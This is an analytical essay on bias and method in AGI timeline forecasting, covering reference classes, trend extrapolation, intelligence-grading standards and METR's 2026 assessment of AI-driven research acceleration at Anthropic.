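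Large building projects show how hard it is to identify a motive even when the bias is obvious. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl examined 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. Costs exceeded estimates by an average of 44.7% for railways, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. They concluded that error could not explain the overruns and that lying was the best explanation. But in later work with Bester, described in Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure Projects History of Understated Costs and Overstated Benefits* (2021), Flyvbjerg identified the root cause as planners' over-optimism about things like geology and changes of plan.

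Choosing the projects with the lowest estimates could produce some of the overruns even if the estimators were neither lying nor optimistic. Suppose ten railways would each cost $1 billion, and honest estimates are spread evenly between $0.7 billion and $1.3 billion. If a ministry builds the three that look cheapest, all three will go over budget. Planners can use data on past overruns to correct their estimates whichever explanation is right.

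The evidence that careers influence AI forecasts consists mostly of suspected incentives. Aschenbrenner runs a fund that invests on the expectation of AGI. Gary Marcus has argued since at least 2022 that deep learning is hitting a wall, and would find it embarrassing to change his position. Yann LeCun argued, as Meta's chief AI scientist, that today's language models can't reach human-level intelligence, and he has proposed a different design. A critic could accuse LeCun of defending his research programme, but he was also contradicting the premise of much of Meta's spending.

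AI Impacts found that public predictions put human-level AI about a decade earlier than surveys do. This finding comes closest to measuring how attention affects forecasts, but selection could explain the gap just as well as exaggeration, since people who expect human-level AI sooner may be more likely to make public predictions.

### Shared communities and funders

Colleagues can influence a result even when nobody stands to gain from it. Measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light, became more accurate as instruments improved. But at any given time they leaned towards the value that physicists then accepted, and the actual errors averaged twice the size of the stated ones. This is probably because physicists looked for faults in their equipment when a number surprised them, but published the numbers they expected. An AI forecaster whose colleagues all expect AGI by 2032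 will probably check a model more carefully if it gives 2060 than if it gives 2031.

A funder can bias what the public hears without changing anyone's mind. Suppose ten forecasters expect AGI in 2028, 2030, 2032 and so on up to 2046, for an average of 2037. A funder who expects it in 2030 finds the three earliest forecasters the most sensible and pays them to work on forecasting full time. The forecasts written up in detail then average 2030. A funder who expected AGI in 2044 would cause an equal bias in the other direction.

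Shared institutions also make agreement between forecasts look like stronger evidence than it is. To support their claim that different methods point to earlier dates, Sarma and colleagues cite an "independent European policy assessment", which found that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. RAND Europe (2025) published that assessment with the Centre for Future Generations. Juijn and Özcan, who co-wrote it, also wrote the Centre's AI scenarios, on which Kokotajlo and Lifland advised. The assessment may well be right, but it adds little independent support because it reviewed the same evidence and came from RAND's own European branch. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that AI companies and forecasters share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors.

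A community also decides which questions to ask. Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress* describes that year's survey respondents as mostly junior, with fairly short timelines and high estimates of the risk of catastrophe. About half of the questions concerned performance on benchmarks related to AI research, which matter most to someone who expects AI to automate that research. Economists who expect slow adoption might have asked how many firms would reorganise their work around AI. Still, the respondents' errors went in both directions, and they expected far too little revenue, so their shared outlook did not make them too optimistic about everything.

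Institutions can also repeatedly forecast that change will come later than it does. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, projected in successive editions of its *World Energy Outlook* that yearly additions of solar power would level off, but they kept growing. Some critics suspected the agency of favouring fossil fuels. The agency has replied that its scenarios show where a given set of policies would lead and are not predictions.

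That is a fair defence of any single edition. But if governments keep strengthening their policies and solar panels keep getting cheaper, scenarios that assume current policies will repeatedly show too little solar power, whatever the agency's staff want, and will mislead readers who use them as forecasts. The AI 2027 timelines supplement has the opposite problem, because it assumes that no government slows AI down.

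### Forecasts that change what they predict

Moore's law began as an observation that the number of components on a chip kept doubling at regular intervals. The semiconductor industry then planned around it. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore as calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the curve. The forecast was accurate partly because chipmakers tried to make it come true. Nobody can measure how much their efforts contributed, because there is no chip industry without the forecast to compare against.

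A forecast can also influence decisions that help make it wrong. In 2001 the White House projected budget surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over ten years. According to Frankel, the projection was a major reason Congress agreed to long-term tax cuts and spending increases, and the ten-year outlook soon became a deficit of $5 trillion.

A forecast that AGI is near may bring it closer by attracting money and talented researchers, or delay it by alarming governments into restricting it. Suppose a team forecasts AGI in 2029, and a government believes the forecast and imposes a two-year delay. In 2030 the team will appear to have been wrong, though its forecast may have been accurate when it was published. If the forecast instead sets off a race between companies, a date that was originally too early may turn out to be right.

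Forecasters can reduce this problem by giving separate dates under different policies. Sarma and colleagues recommend such conditional forecasts because they show decision-makers how their choices would affect the outcome. Conditional forecasts would also make it harder to choose a date for its political effect, since a reader could ask what the same model implies if governments do nothing.

### How far to discount an interested forecaster

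The people with the strongest incentives often have the best information. Kokotajlo and his co-authors relied partly on his experience at OpenAI, and company researchers see models before anyone else. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that companies hold the most useful data on how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators such as METR have to ask for access. Even when a company agrees, the public's view can be very limited, as Anthropic's redactions show.

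Insiders can be honest and still give inaccurate reports, despite their access. In METR's randomised trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. They had no obvious financial reason to overstate the tools' benefits. AI has improved greatly since then, but staff at AI companies could misjudge their own speed in the same way, regardless of what their employer wants them to say.

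An incentive to say something makes the statement less informative without making it false. A reader can work out how much less from the chance that the forecaster would have said the same thing in either case:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if AGI is near / chance of the statement if it is not)

Suppose a reader gives AGI within five years a 40% chance, and an AI company then predicts that it will arrive in that time. If the company had a 95% chance of predicting this if it were true and an 80% chance if it were false, the reader's estimate should rise only to 44%. The same prediction from an outsider who had a 70% chance of making it if it were true and a 20% chance if it were false should raise the estimate from 40% to 70%. If the company instead said that AGI was more than five years away, the reader's estimate should fall from 40% to 14%, because on these assumptions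 the company would say this 5% of the time when AGI is within five years and 20% of the time when it isn't.

Statements against a speaker's financial interest deserve extra weight. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. Several of the AI company employees whom Palisade Research interviewed also described serious dangers from their employers' products. This is good evidence that they were sincere, but weaker evidence that their forecast dates are right. Sincere people can still be influenced by colleagues, and claiming that AGI is near and dangerous may win someone an audience even if it costs them money.

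Researchers could partly repeat Michaely and Womack's test by comparing how well company staff and outsiders answer the same short-term questions about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) sets out to analyse experts' views within and across such groups. If company staff gave earlier dates, the reason could be either bias or better information. Bias would be more likely if they consistently overestimated next year's progress when outsiders didn't, or if they moved their dates earlier after good results but didn't move them later after bad ones.

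## Grounding forecasts in base rates, trends and models

Outsiders can rarely tell how much an employer or colleagues have influenced a forecaster's predicted date for AGI, but they can ask what data it is based on. A forecaster can compare AGI with past projects, extend a measured trend, or build a model from quantities that can be estimated separately. All three methods make mistakes easier to find, but bias can still affect the choice of past projects, time period or model inputs.

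### Learning from past projects

Planners often estimate a project's cost by adding up its parts, which leaves out unexpected problems. Reference class forecasting starts from what happened to similar projects. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) sets out the method in three steps. The forecaster picks a class of past projects that is broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable to the new one. She works out how their outcomes were distributed, and then decides where the new project belongs in that distribution.

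Suppose a city expects a tram line to cost $1 billion, and the final costs of ten earlier lines differed from their budgets by −10%, 0%, 5%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 150%. Five lines came in at 25% over budget or less and five at 35% over or more, so a budget of about $1.3 billion gives the city an even chance of staying within it. Eight came in at 70% over or less, so a budget of $1.7 billion gives it an 80% chance. In practice, ten projects are too few. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019) suggests at least 20 to 30, although a British *Peer review of optimism bias research report* called for better evidence for that number from forecasts checked against actual costs.

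The city may argue, perhaps correctly, that its own line is simpler than most, but every planner has a reason to say so. The Muskrat Falls report therefore asks for hard evidence before anyone adjusts the result, since an adjustment made without it can reintroduce optimism.

Britain made reference class forecasting compulsory for large public projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that 39 large transport projects approved after the change exceeded their budgets by 5% on average, compared with 38% for public projects before it. The British budgets were meant to be sufficient half the time, and 62% of the projects stayed within them. American planners, who used simulations without reference classes, set budgets meant to be sufficient 70% of the time, but only 53% of their projects stayed within them. Chance could explain the gap between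 the British result and its target, but a shortfall as large as the American one would occur by chance well under 1% of the time in a sample of 68 projects.

The British improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Park took the 38% from an earlier review of 50 public projects because the original records no longer existed. The two sets of projects may not be fully comparable, and she left out cancelled projects. Even after the change, individual results ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. The method seems to have removed most of the bias but left a lot of noise, as one would expect if it mainly raised budgets by a typical amount.

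*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 papers and finds that other evaluations of the method are mostly favourable. But Icelandic road planners had little to gain from it, because their forecasts were already good. In a study of hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, the method would have prevented some worthwhile dams as well as some bad ones. According to the review, a narrower reference class resembles the new project more closely but contains fewer cases.

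### A base rate for AGI

That trade-off is severe for AGI because nobody has built it. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) recommends reference classes for most projects but concedes that they may fail to predict outcomes without historical precedent. Forecasters can still ask how long other ambitious inventions took, as Davidson (2021) did for Open Philanthropy in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*.

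Davidson began with Laplace's rule of succession, under which the next attempt after n failures in a row has a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. AI research began in 1956, so if each year counts as one attempt, there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020. The rule gives AGI a 1 in 66 chance of arriving in 2021 and about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2036. But applied in 1956, it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years, which is absurdly high for such an ambitious project.

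He therefore replaced the 50% with a smaller first-year chance, 1/N, and used reference classes to choose N. In his simplest version, the chance of AGI in the next k years, after n years without it, works out as:

k / (N + n + k − 1)

With N = 300, n = 64 and k = 16, this is 16/379, or 4.2%. The table shows the formula's results for the values and limits he drew from three of his four reference classes. He considered mathematical conjectures the least informative of the four.

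| Reference class | First-year chance | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies that a scientific field is trying to build, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 12% |
| The same class, conservative estimate | 1/300 | 4.2% |
| The same class, lower limit | 1/3,000 | 0.5% |
| Developments that transformed work and society, upper limit | 1/130 | 7.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 6.4% |

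Forecasts can vary widely even within a single reference class. Davidson thought the most relevant class was technologies that a scientific field is trying to build, but his optimistic and conservative estimates based on that class differ by a factor of three. His 11 examples had a median completion time of 75 years, but all of them were successes. He tried to adjust for this, but the size of the adjustment was a judgment call.

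The estimate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Counting work by researchers instead of calendar years raises his central estimate from 4% to 8%, and counting growth in computing power raises it to 15%, because he expected both to grow quickly before 2036. He combined the versions into an overall estimate of 8%, with a plausible range of 1 to 18%, using weights he set by intuition. He also sometimes adjusted the inputs if the resulting probability of AGI seemed unreasonable. This can catch an implausible input, but it also lets the forecaster's existing opinion about AGI influence a calculation meant to test it.

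Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AI is to AGI. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, his simplest version with N = 300 gives it a 2.6% chance of arriving in the following ten years. That figure would be the same even if AI had made no progress since 2020. He therefore offered his estimates as a starting point for people to update.

The choice of starting estimate still matters a great deal after strong evidence. Suppose a reader sees evidence that is ten times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. A starting estimate of 1% rises to 9%, 8% rises to 47%, and 18% rises to 69%.

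### How far to trust a trend

A forecaster who has measurements of progress can extend the trend instead. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well this works with cost data on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and polyester fibre. For every possible starting year, they calculated the average rate of improvement over the previous five years, extended it for up to 20 years, and compared the results with the actual costs. This gave them 6,391 forecasts.

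Because technologies tend to improve by a percentage each year, they worked with the logarithm of cost. In their basic model, the expected squared error grows in proportion to:

τ + τ²/m

Here τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to measure the trend. The first term comes from random shocks that accumulate over time. The second comes from misestimating the rate of improvement, which adds more error with every year of the forecast. With m = 5, the expression equals 30 for a forecast ten years ahead and 100 for one twenty years ahead, so the typical error is about 1.8 times as large at twenty years as at ten. Using 16 yearly changes instead of five reduces the typical ten-year error by about a quarter.

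Errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. A model in which unusually good or bad years tend to cluster fitted better. Farmer and Lafond found no clear bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than predicted, though they had less data for those horizons. The technologies that improved fastest were also the least predictable, which is a reason for caution when extrapolating AI trends that double within months.

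These results may make extrapolation look somewhat too reliable. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because these showed no clear improvement over the whole record, including the years to be forecast. A real forecaster could not have known which technologies to drop. However, Farmer and Lafond report that leaving out various parts of the data did not change their basic results.

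Agreement between two trends is also weaker evidence than it looks. Moore's law, in its general form, predicts that costs fall with time, while Wright's law predicts that they fall with cumulative production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one method predicted too much or too little progress, the other usually erred in the same direction by a similar amount.

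### From two days of work to a month

METR's time horizons show how much the choice of data can matter. Suppose a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. Reaching the same success rate on tasks that take a working month, or about 167 hours, would require 3.4 doublings. METR has fitted a doubling time of 89 days to models released since 2024, and one of 207 days to the period from 2019 to 2025. Those doublings would take about 300 days at the first rate and 700 days at the second.

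| Time horizon to reach | Doublings from 16 hours | At 89 days each | At 207 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 10 months | 23 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 20 months | 47 months |

Farmer and Lafond's forecasts grew more accurate as they used longer records, up to the 16 yearly changes they tested, which supports using the slower rate. But a longer record helps only if the underlying rate is stable. If AI companies found a better way to train models in 2024, the older measurements describe a process that has ended. Someone who already expects AGI soon will find this convincing, while a sceptic may see a temporary burst of progress, and the doubling times alone can't settle which of them is right.

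The forecaster also has to choose whether to start from the fitted line, on the assumption that progress will return to it, or from the latest measurement. The two can differ. Sarma and colleagues note that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, was above the exponential trend. Farmer and Lafond found that starting from the latest measurement gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

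However, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If the model's true time horizon were 8 hours, reaching a working month would take one extra doubling, which would add three months at the faster rate or seven at the slower one. The warning matters even more at the end of the forecast, because METR could not use the same tasks to confirm that a model had reached 167 hours. Naam's data on AI companies also suggest that a model that handles month-long test tasks might still fail at a month of real research.

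### Splitting a forecast into parts

A model can include causes that a trend leaves out, such as a slowdown in investment. An influential early example is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), written at Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computation developers would need to train a transformative AI, meaning one with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She then estimated how quickly better algorithms would reduce that amount, how quickly computing would get cheaper, and how much developers would spend. The forecast date is when they can first afford enough computation.

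Cotra based the amount of computation needed partly on comparisons with biology. If a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, it performs roughly 10^24 in its first 30 years. She estimated that all the brains in the evolutionary history that led to humans performed about 10^41. She gave some weight to both anchors and to several in between. Aschenbrenner later estimated that the computation developers can afford, adjusted for better algorithms, grows tenfold a year. At that rate, moving from the lower anchor to the higher one would delay the forecast by 17 years.

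In 2020 Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050. In August 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because AI had progressed quickly and partly because she had a somewhat lower bar for "transformative" in mind, so only part of the ten-year shift came from new evidence about AI. Readers could see this because she had set out the parts of her forecast separately, which also let them reject one part, such as the comparison with evolution, without discarding the rest.

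Sensitivity analysis shows which parts matter most. The forecaster changes one input, keeps the others fixed, and sees how far the answer moves. A small model that Lifland and colleagues published in August 2026 makes this easy to follow. It starts from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. The time until an automated coder arrives is then:

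doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and a required uplift of 20. These estimates give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. The table changes one estimate at a time, using other figures that he and his co-authors discuss.

| Change | Months until an automated coder |
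|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 |
| Required uplift is 32 | 25 |

The most important input here is the current uplift from AI, which researchers could measure better. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of about 4 in an internal survey, though they may have overestimated it. A forecaster who relies on the survey will therefore get a much earlier date than one who relies on the study.

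Changing one input at a time understates the total uncertainty, because several estimates can be wrong at once. An uplift of 4 and a doubling time of 3.5 months would put the automated coder about nine months away, while an uplift of 1.04 and a required uplift of 32 would put it four years away. Changing the inputs also doesn't test the formula, and every row in the table is wrong if uplift stops growing exponentially at 5.

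Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of 5 months, longer than the survey data suggested, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. That may have improved his estimate, but it makes agreement between his forecast and theirs less informative. The team was also encouraged that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates. But in the full model, each is a way of estimating how much effective compute an automated coder needs, and the rest of the model is the same. If the team overestimated how quickly effective compute will grow, for example, all three dates would be too early.

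### Publishing the alternatives

Forecasters can make their judgements easier to check by also publishing the results of the modelling choices they rejected. Readers may mistake a claim that AI will handle month-long tasks in 10 months for a measurement unless they also see that a longer data record gives 23 months. Davidson and the AI 2027 team went further and put calculators online so that sceptics can enter other numbers.

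Publishing alternative assumptions helps less if one person picks them all. A forecaster could offer five doubling times between 80 and 100 days and appear thorough without including a slow case. This would be harder if a critic chose some of the reference classes, periods and parameter values before anyone calculated the dates.

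## Grading sources, structured review and scoring

Letting critics choose some of a model's inputs helps only if there is good evidence to choose from. In November 2026 one report about one company changed several prominent forecasts of advanced AI, although the company had kept most of the report's evidence secret. Intelligence analysts often work with reports they can't check, and they have developed ways to grade them.

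### The Admiralty code

British naval intelligence devised the Admiralty code around the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version of it. An analyst gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content.

| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
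| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

The two grades are separate because a reliable source can pass on a mistake and a habitual liar can tell the truth. F and 6 mean that there isn't enough information to judge, so they are not the worst grades. An informant who has never reported before gets an F, which may later become an A.

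In practice, analysts struggle to keep the two grades apart. Baker, McKendry and Mace studied an American army exercise in 1968 and found that most ratings were matching pairs such as B2 or C3, which suggests the officers were making one judgement rather than two. In *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2022) showed professional analysts every combination of letter and number and asked how likely the information was to be accurate. The more the two grades conflicted, the less the analysts agreed with one another and with their own earlier answers for the same combination. The samples were small, with 25 analysts in one experiment and 27 in the other, but the result casts doubt on the code because the main reason to have two scales is that the grades can conflict.

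### The American standard for finished analysis

Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets standards for whole reports by American intelligence agencies. Its requirements include describing the quality of sources, separating information from assumptions and judgements, considering alternative explanations, and explaining why a judgement has changed. The directive also gives probability words fixed meanings, such as 55 to 80% for "likely" and 80 to 95% for "very likely". Analysts must state their confidence separately from the probability, since someone can be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

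Fixed meanings for probability words help only if readers can see them. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 924 people. Without a guide, an average of 32% of readers' interpretations matched the directive's meanings. Printing the numbers in brackets after each word raised this to 66%, while a table that readers had to click on made little difference. A scenario writer can avoid the problem by giving the probability as a number.

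Judging whether a report meets the standards is also hard. In *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019), 15 trained raters used criteria based on the directive to score 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual raters' scores were unreliable, but averages were much more consistent, and the paper recommends at least three raters per report. But the study measured whether raters agreed about the quality of the reasoning, and a well-reasoned report can still reach a false conclusion.

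### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is hard to grade under either system. METR had previously measured AI models mostly from outside the companies that made them. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR internal benchmark scores, figures on computing power and headcount, and about 15 interviews with staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

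In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Zvi quotes METR as saying the full report ran to about 100 pages.

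Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would damage Anthropic commercially and give other developers a roadmap. This reason is plausible, but it means that METR's conclusions about the causes of the speed-up are the hardest for the public to check, because Anthropic most wanted to hide the evidence for them.

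The evidence seems to justify these grades under the Admiralty code:

| Claim | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models have improved faster since October 2025 | B2 | Most versions of the analysis show it |
| Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before | B3 | Other reasonable analyses give very different figures |
| AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration | B3 | METR calls it a guess, and most of the best evidence is secret |
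| Staff are 12 times as productive with AI | D4 | People judge their own speed badly |
| Anthropic redacted much of the important evidence | B1 | Anthropic confirms that it redacted a lot |

METR gets a B rather than an A because it has no scored record of estimating how fast a company's research is accelerating, and because Anthropic chose which data to share. Zvi reports that Anthropic withheld some relevant information it considered too sensitive. But he also notes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so confirmation bias alone is unlikely to explain the result.

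The last claim gets a 1 because Anthropic admitted to the redactions and had no reason to exaggerate them. The number of newspapers that reported METR's findings should not raise any of the grades. For example, NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* shares much of its text with the ETV Bharat article and with Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, so the three amount to one news story about one report.

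### Has progress doubled?

METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including unreleased models affects the estimate. Zvi notes that an earlier estimate without the newest internal models was about 1.7.

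The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers chance variation in the scores but not the choice of method. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative methods. The estimate using models from all developers was 1.4, which lies outside the interval. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. If the first explanation is right, the baseline was too low and some of the measured acceleration is an artefact.

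The philosopher Toby Ord reached 1.4 with a different argument. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, explains his argument that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. A straight line fitted to scores from before and after such a jump will be too steep. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, but this doesn't fully answer Ord, because one unusually large increase can distort a short record even if the long-run growth rate is unchanged.

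Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the index was only the part of METR's case that Anthropic had left public. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, which is a reason to trust the estimate more than the index alone would justify. But METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it might not settle the matter.

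METR's overall judgement allows for much of this. METR estimates a speed-up of about 2 and would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. By the standards of ICD 203, the report does well at separating its subjective conclusions from its measurements and at listing reasons why it might be wrong in either direction, but less well at stating probabilities. "Would not be surprised" could mean a 10% chance of a speed-up below 1.3 or a 25% chance, and these would justify quite different forecasts.

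All of these figures concern well-specified tasks, which a program or another AI model can grade. Messier work may have improved less. Rodriguez points out that the index can also miss progress, because AI's mathematics scores have not been rising much faster even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

### What caused it

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The timing supports a large role for AI, since scores began to rise faster around when Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. However, METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

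Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, put the share below 50%. He used a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which:

software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

Suppose AI has the same effect as doubling Anthropic's research staff. If computing power for experiments stayed the same, progress would be 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. If Anthropic also doubled that computing power to test the extra ideas, progress would be twice as fast. On this reading, AI's labour provides only 46% of the increase in speed.

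METR's finding about training computation doesn't rule this out, because Tadepalli is writing about the computation used for experiments. But his argument rests on Anthropic's incentives, and outsiders can't see what the company actually did. The dispute is also partly about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI indirectly caused that part of the gain too. The distinction between AI and computing power still matters for forecasts, because a company can run out of chips even while its AI keeps improving.

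The staff polls are much weaker evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gathered this from informal Slack polls and interviews. If everyone at Anthropic were 12 times as productive, Greenblatt's formula would imply progress 3.9 times as fast even with no extra computing power for experiments, well above the threefold speedup that would not surprise METR.

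METR (2026) had criticised a similar source six months earlier. Its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its sample size, the framing and coarseness of its questions, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. The last objection draws on METR's own trial, in which developers felt faster with AI but were slower. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* explains that the trial covered 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, but included only 16 developers. The polls may be more useful as a trend, since the figure had doubled within months, but only if respondents exaggerated to the same degree each time.

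### A threshold at exactly two

Anthropic had a reason to care whether the speed-up was slightly above or below two. Its safety policy sets a threshold that requires progress to be twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Crossing that threshold would require the company to have stronger security and monitoring in place.

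In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

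This measurement is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. Under ICD 203, an analyst who thought the true figure was equally likely to be above or below 2 would have had to write "roughly even chance". "Not yet" is consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it omits the uncertainty that mattered to readers.

Anthropic has since changed its position. Cotra writes that Anthropic said in its share-offering documents in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Rodriguez reports that it said in a later filing that it had crossed the threshold. This is some confirmation of METR's finding, because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors. The statements are only partly against Anthropic's interest, though, since investors may pay more for a company whose AI is speeding up its own development.

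### From a doubling to a factor of 1.7

Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, by combining METR's central estimates that progress had doubled in speed and that AI's share of the speedup was about 80%. If the effects of different causes multiply, AI's contribution would be 2^0.8, or 1.74, which is close to their figure. If the effects add, AI contributes 80% of the extra progress, and the factor is 1.8. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimates.

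| Total speed-up | AI's share | AI's factor if effects multiply | AI's factor if effects add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.31 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.74 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 80% | 2.41 | 2.60 |

1.7 is therefore a fair summary of METR's central view, but it combines two B3 claims and can't be more credible than either. Lifland and colleagues gave METR's range at the start of their post and made their inference conditional on METR being right. They then selected the runs of their own model that matched the estimate, which contributed to moving their forecasts much earlier. Results for 1.3, 1.7 and 2.4 would have shown how much of the revision depended on the central figure.

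Lifland and colleagues also used several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates in 2027 or 2028. These are not fully independent, because several rely on Anthropic's data. One extends the productivity gains that staff report, and another extends Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research AI has automated. If Anthropic's data overstate AI's contribution, several of the methods will give dates that are too early.

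### Checking that a citation is real

Grading assumes that the source exists and that someone has read it. Language models sometimes invent references or attach a real paper to a claim it doesn't support, so the references in a report they draft, such as the RAND review by Sarma and colleagues, need to be checked before grading. An invented reference is usually easy to catch by searching for its title, but an unsupported claim takes longer because the checker has to find the relevant passage in the paper.

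Neither check would have shown that the "independent" European assessment cited in the RAND review came partly from RAND itself. To notice this, a checker has to ask who wrote the cited work and what evidence they used.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Once the evidence is graded, an analyst can draw a conclusion from it using analysis of competing hypotheses, a method that many intelligence agencies teach and that is designed to reduce confirmation bias. The analyst lists all the plausible explanations in columns and the evidence in rows, marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it.

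For Anthropic's acceleration, the columns might be help from AI, more computing power for experiments, and an unusually slow earlier period. The staff polls fit all three explanations, because people could overestimate AI's help whatever caused the acceleration. An analyst using this method would therefore look for evidence that separates the explanations, such as Anthropic's past spending on experiments. METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers fits a slow earlier period better than a true doubling.

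In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not on a problem with known correct probabilities. The analysts trained in the method did not follow all of its steps. The evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate.

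A related paper, *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* by Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), found that analysts who used the method were slightly less accurate than those who did not, but better at judging which information was useful. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly, and then averaging them across analysts, reduced the average error by 61%.

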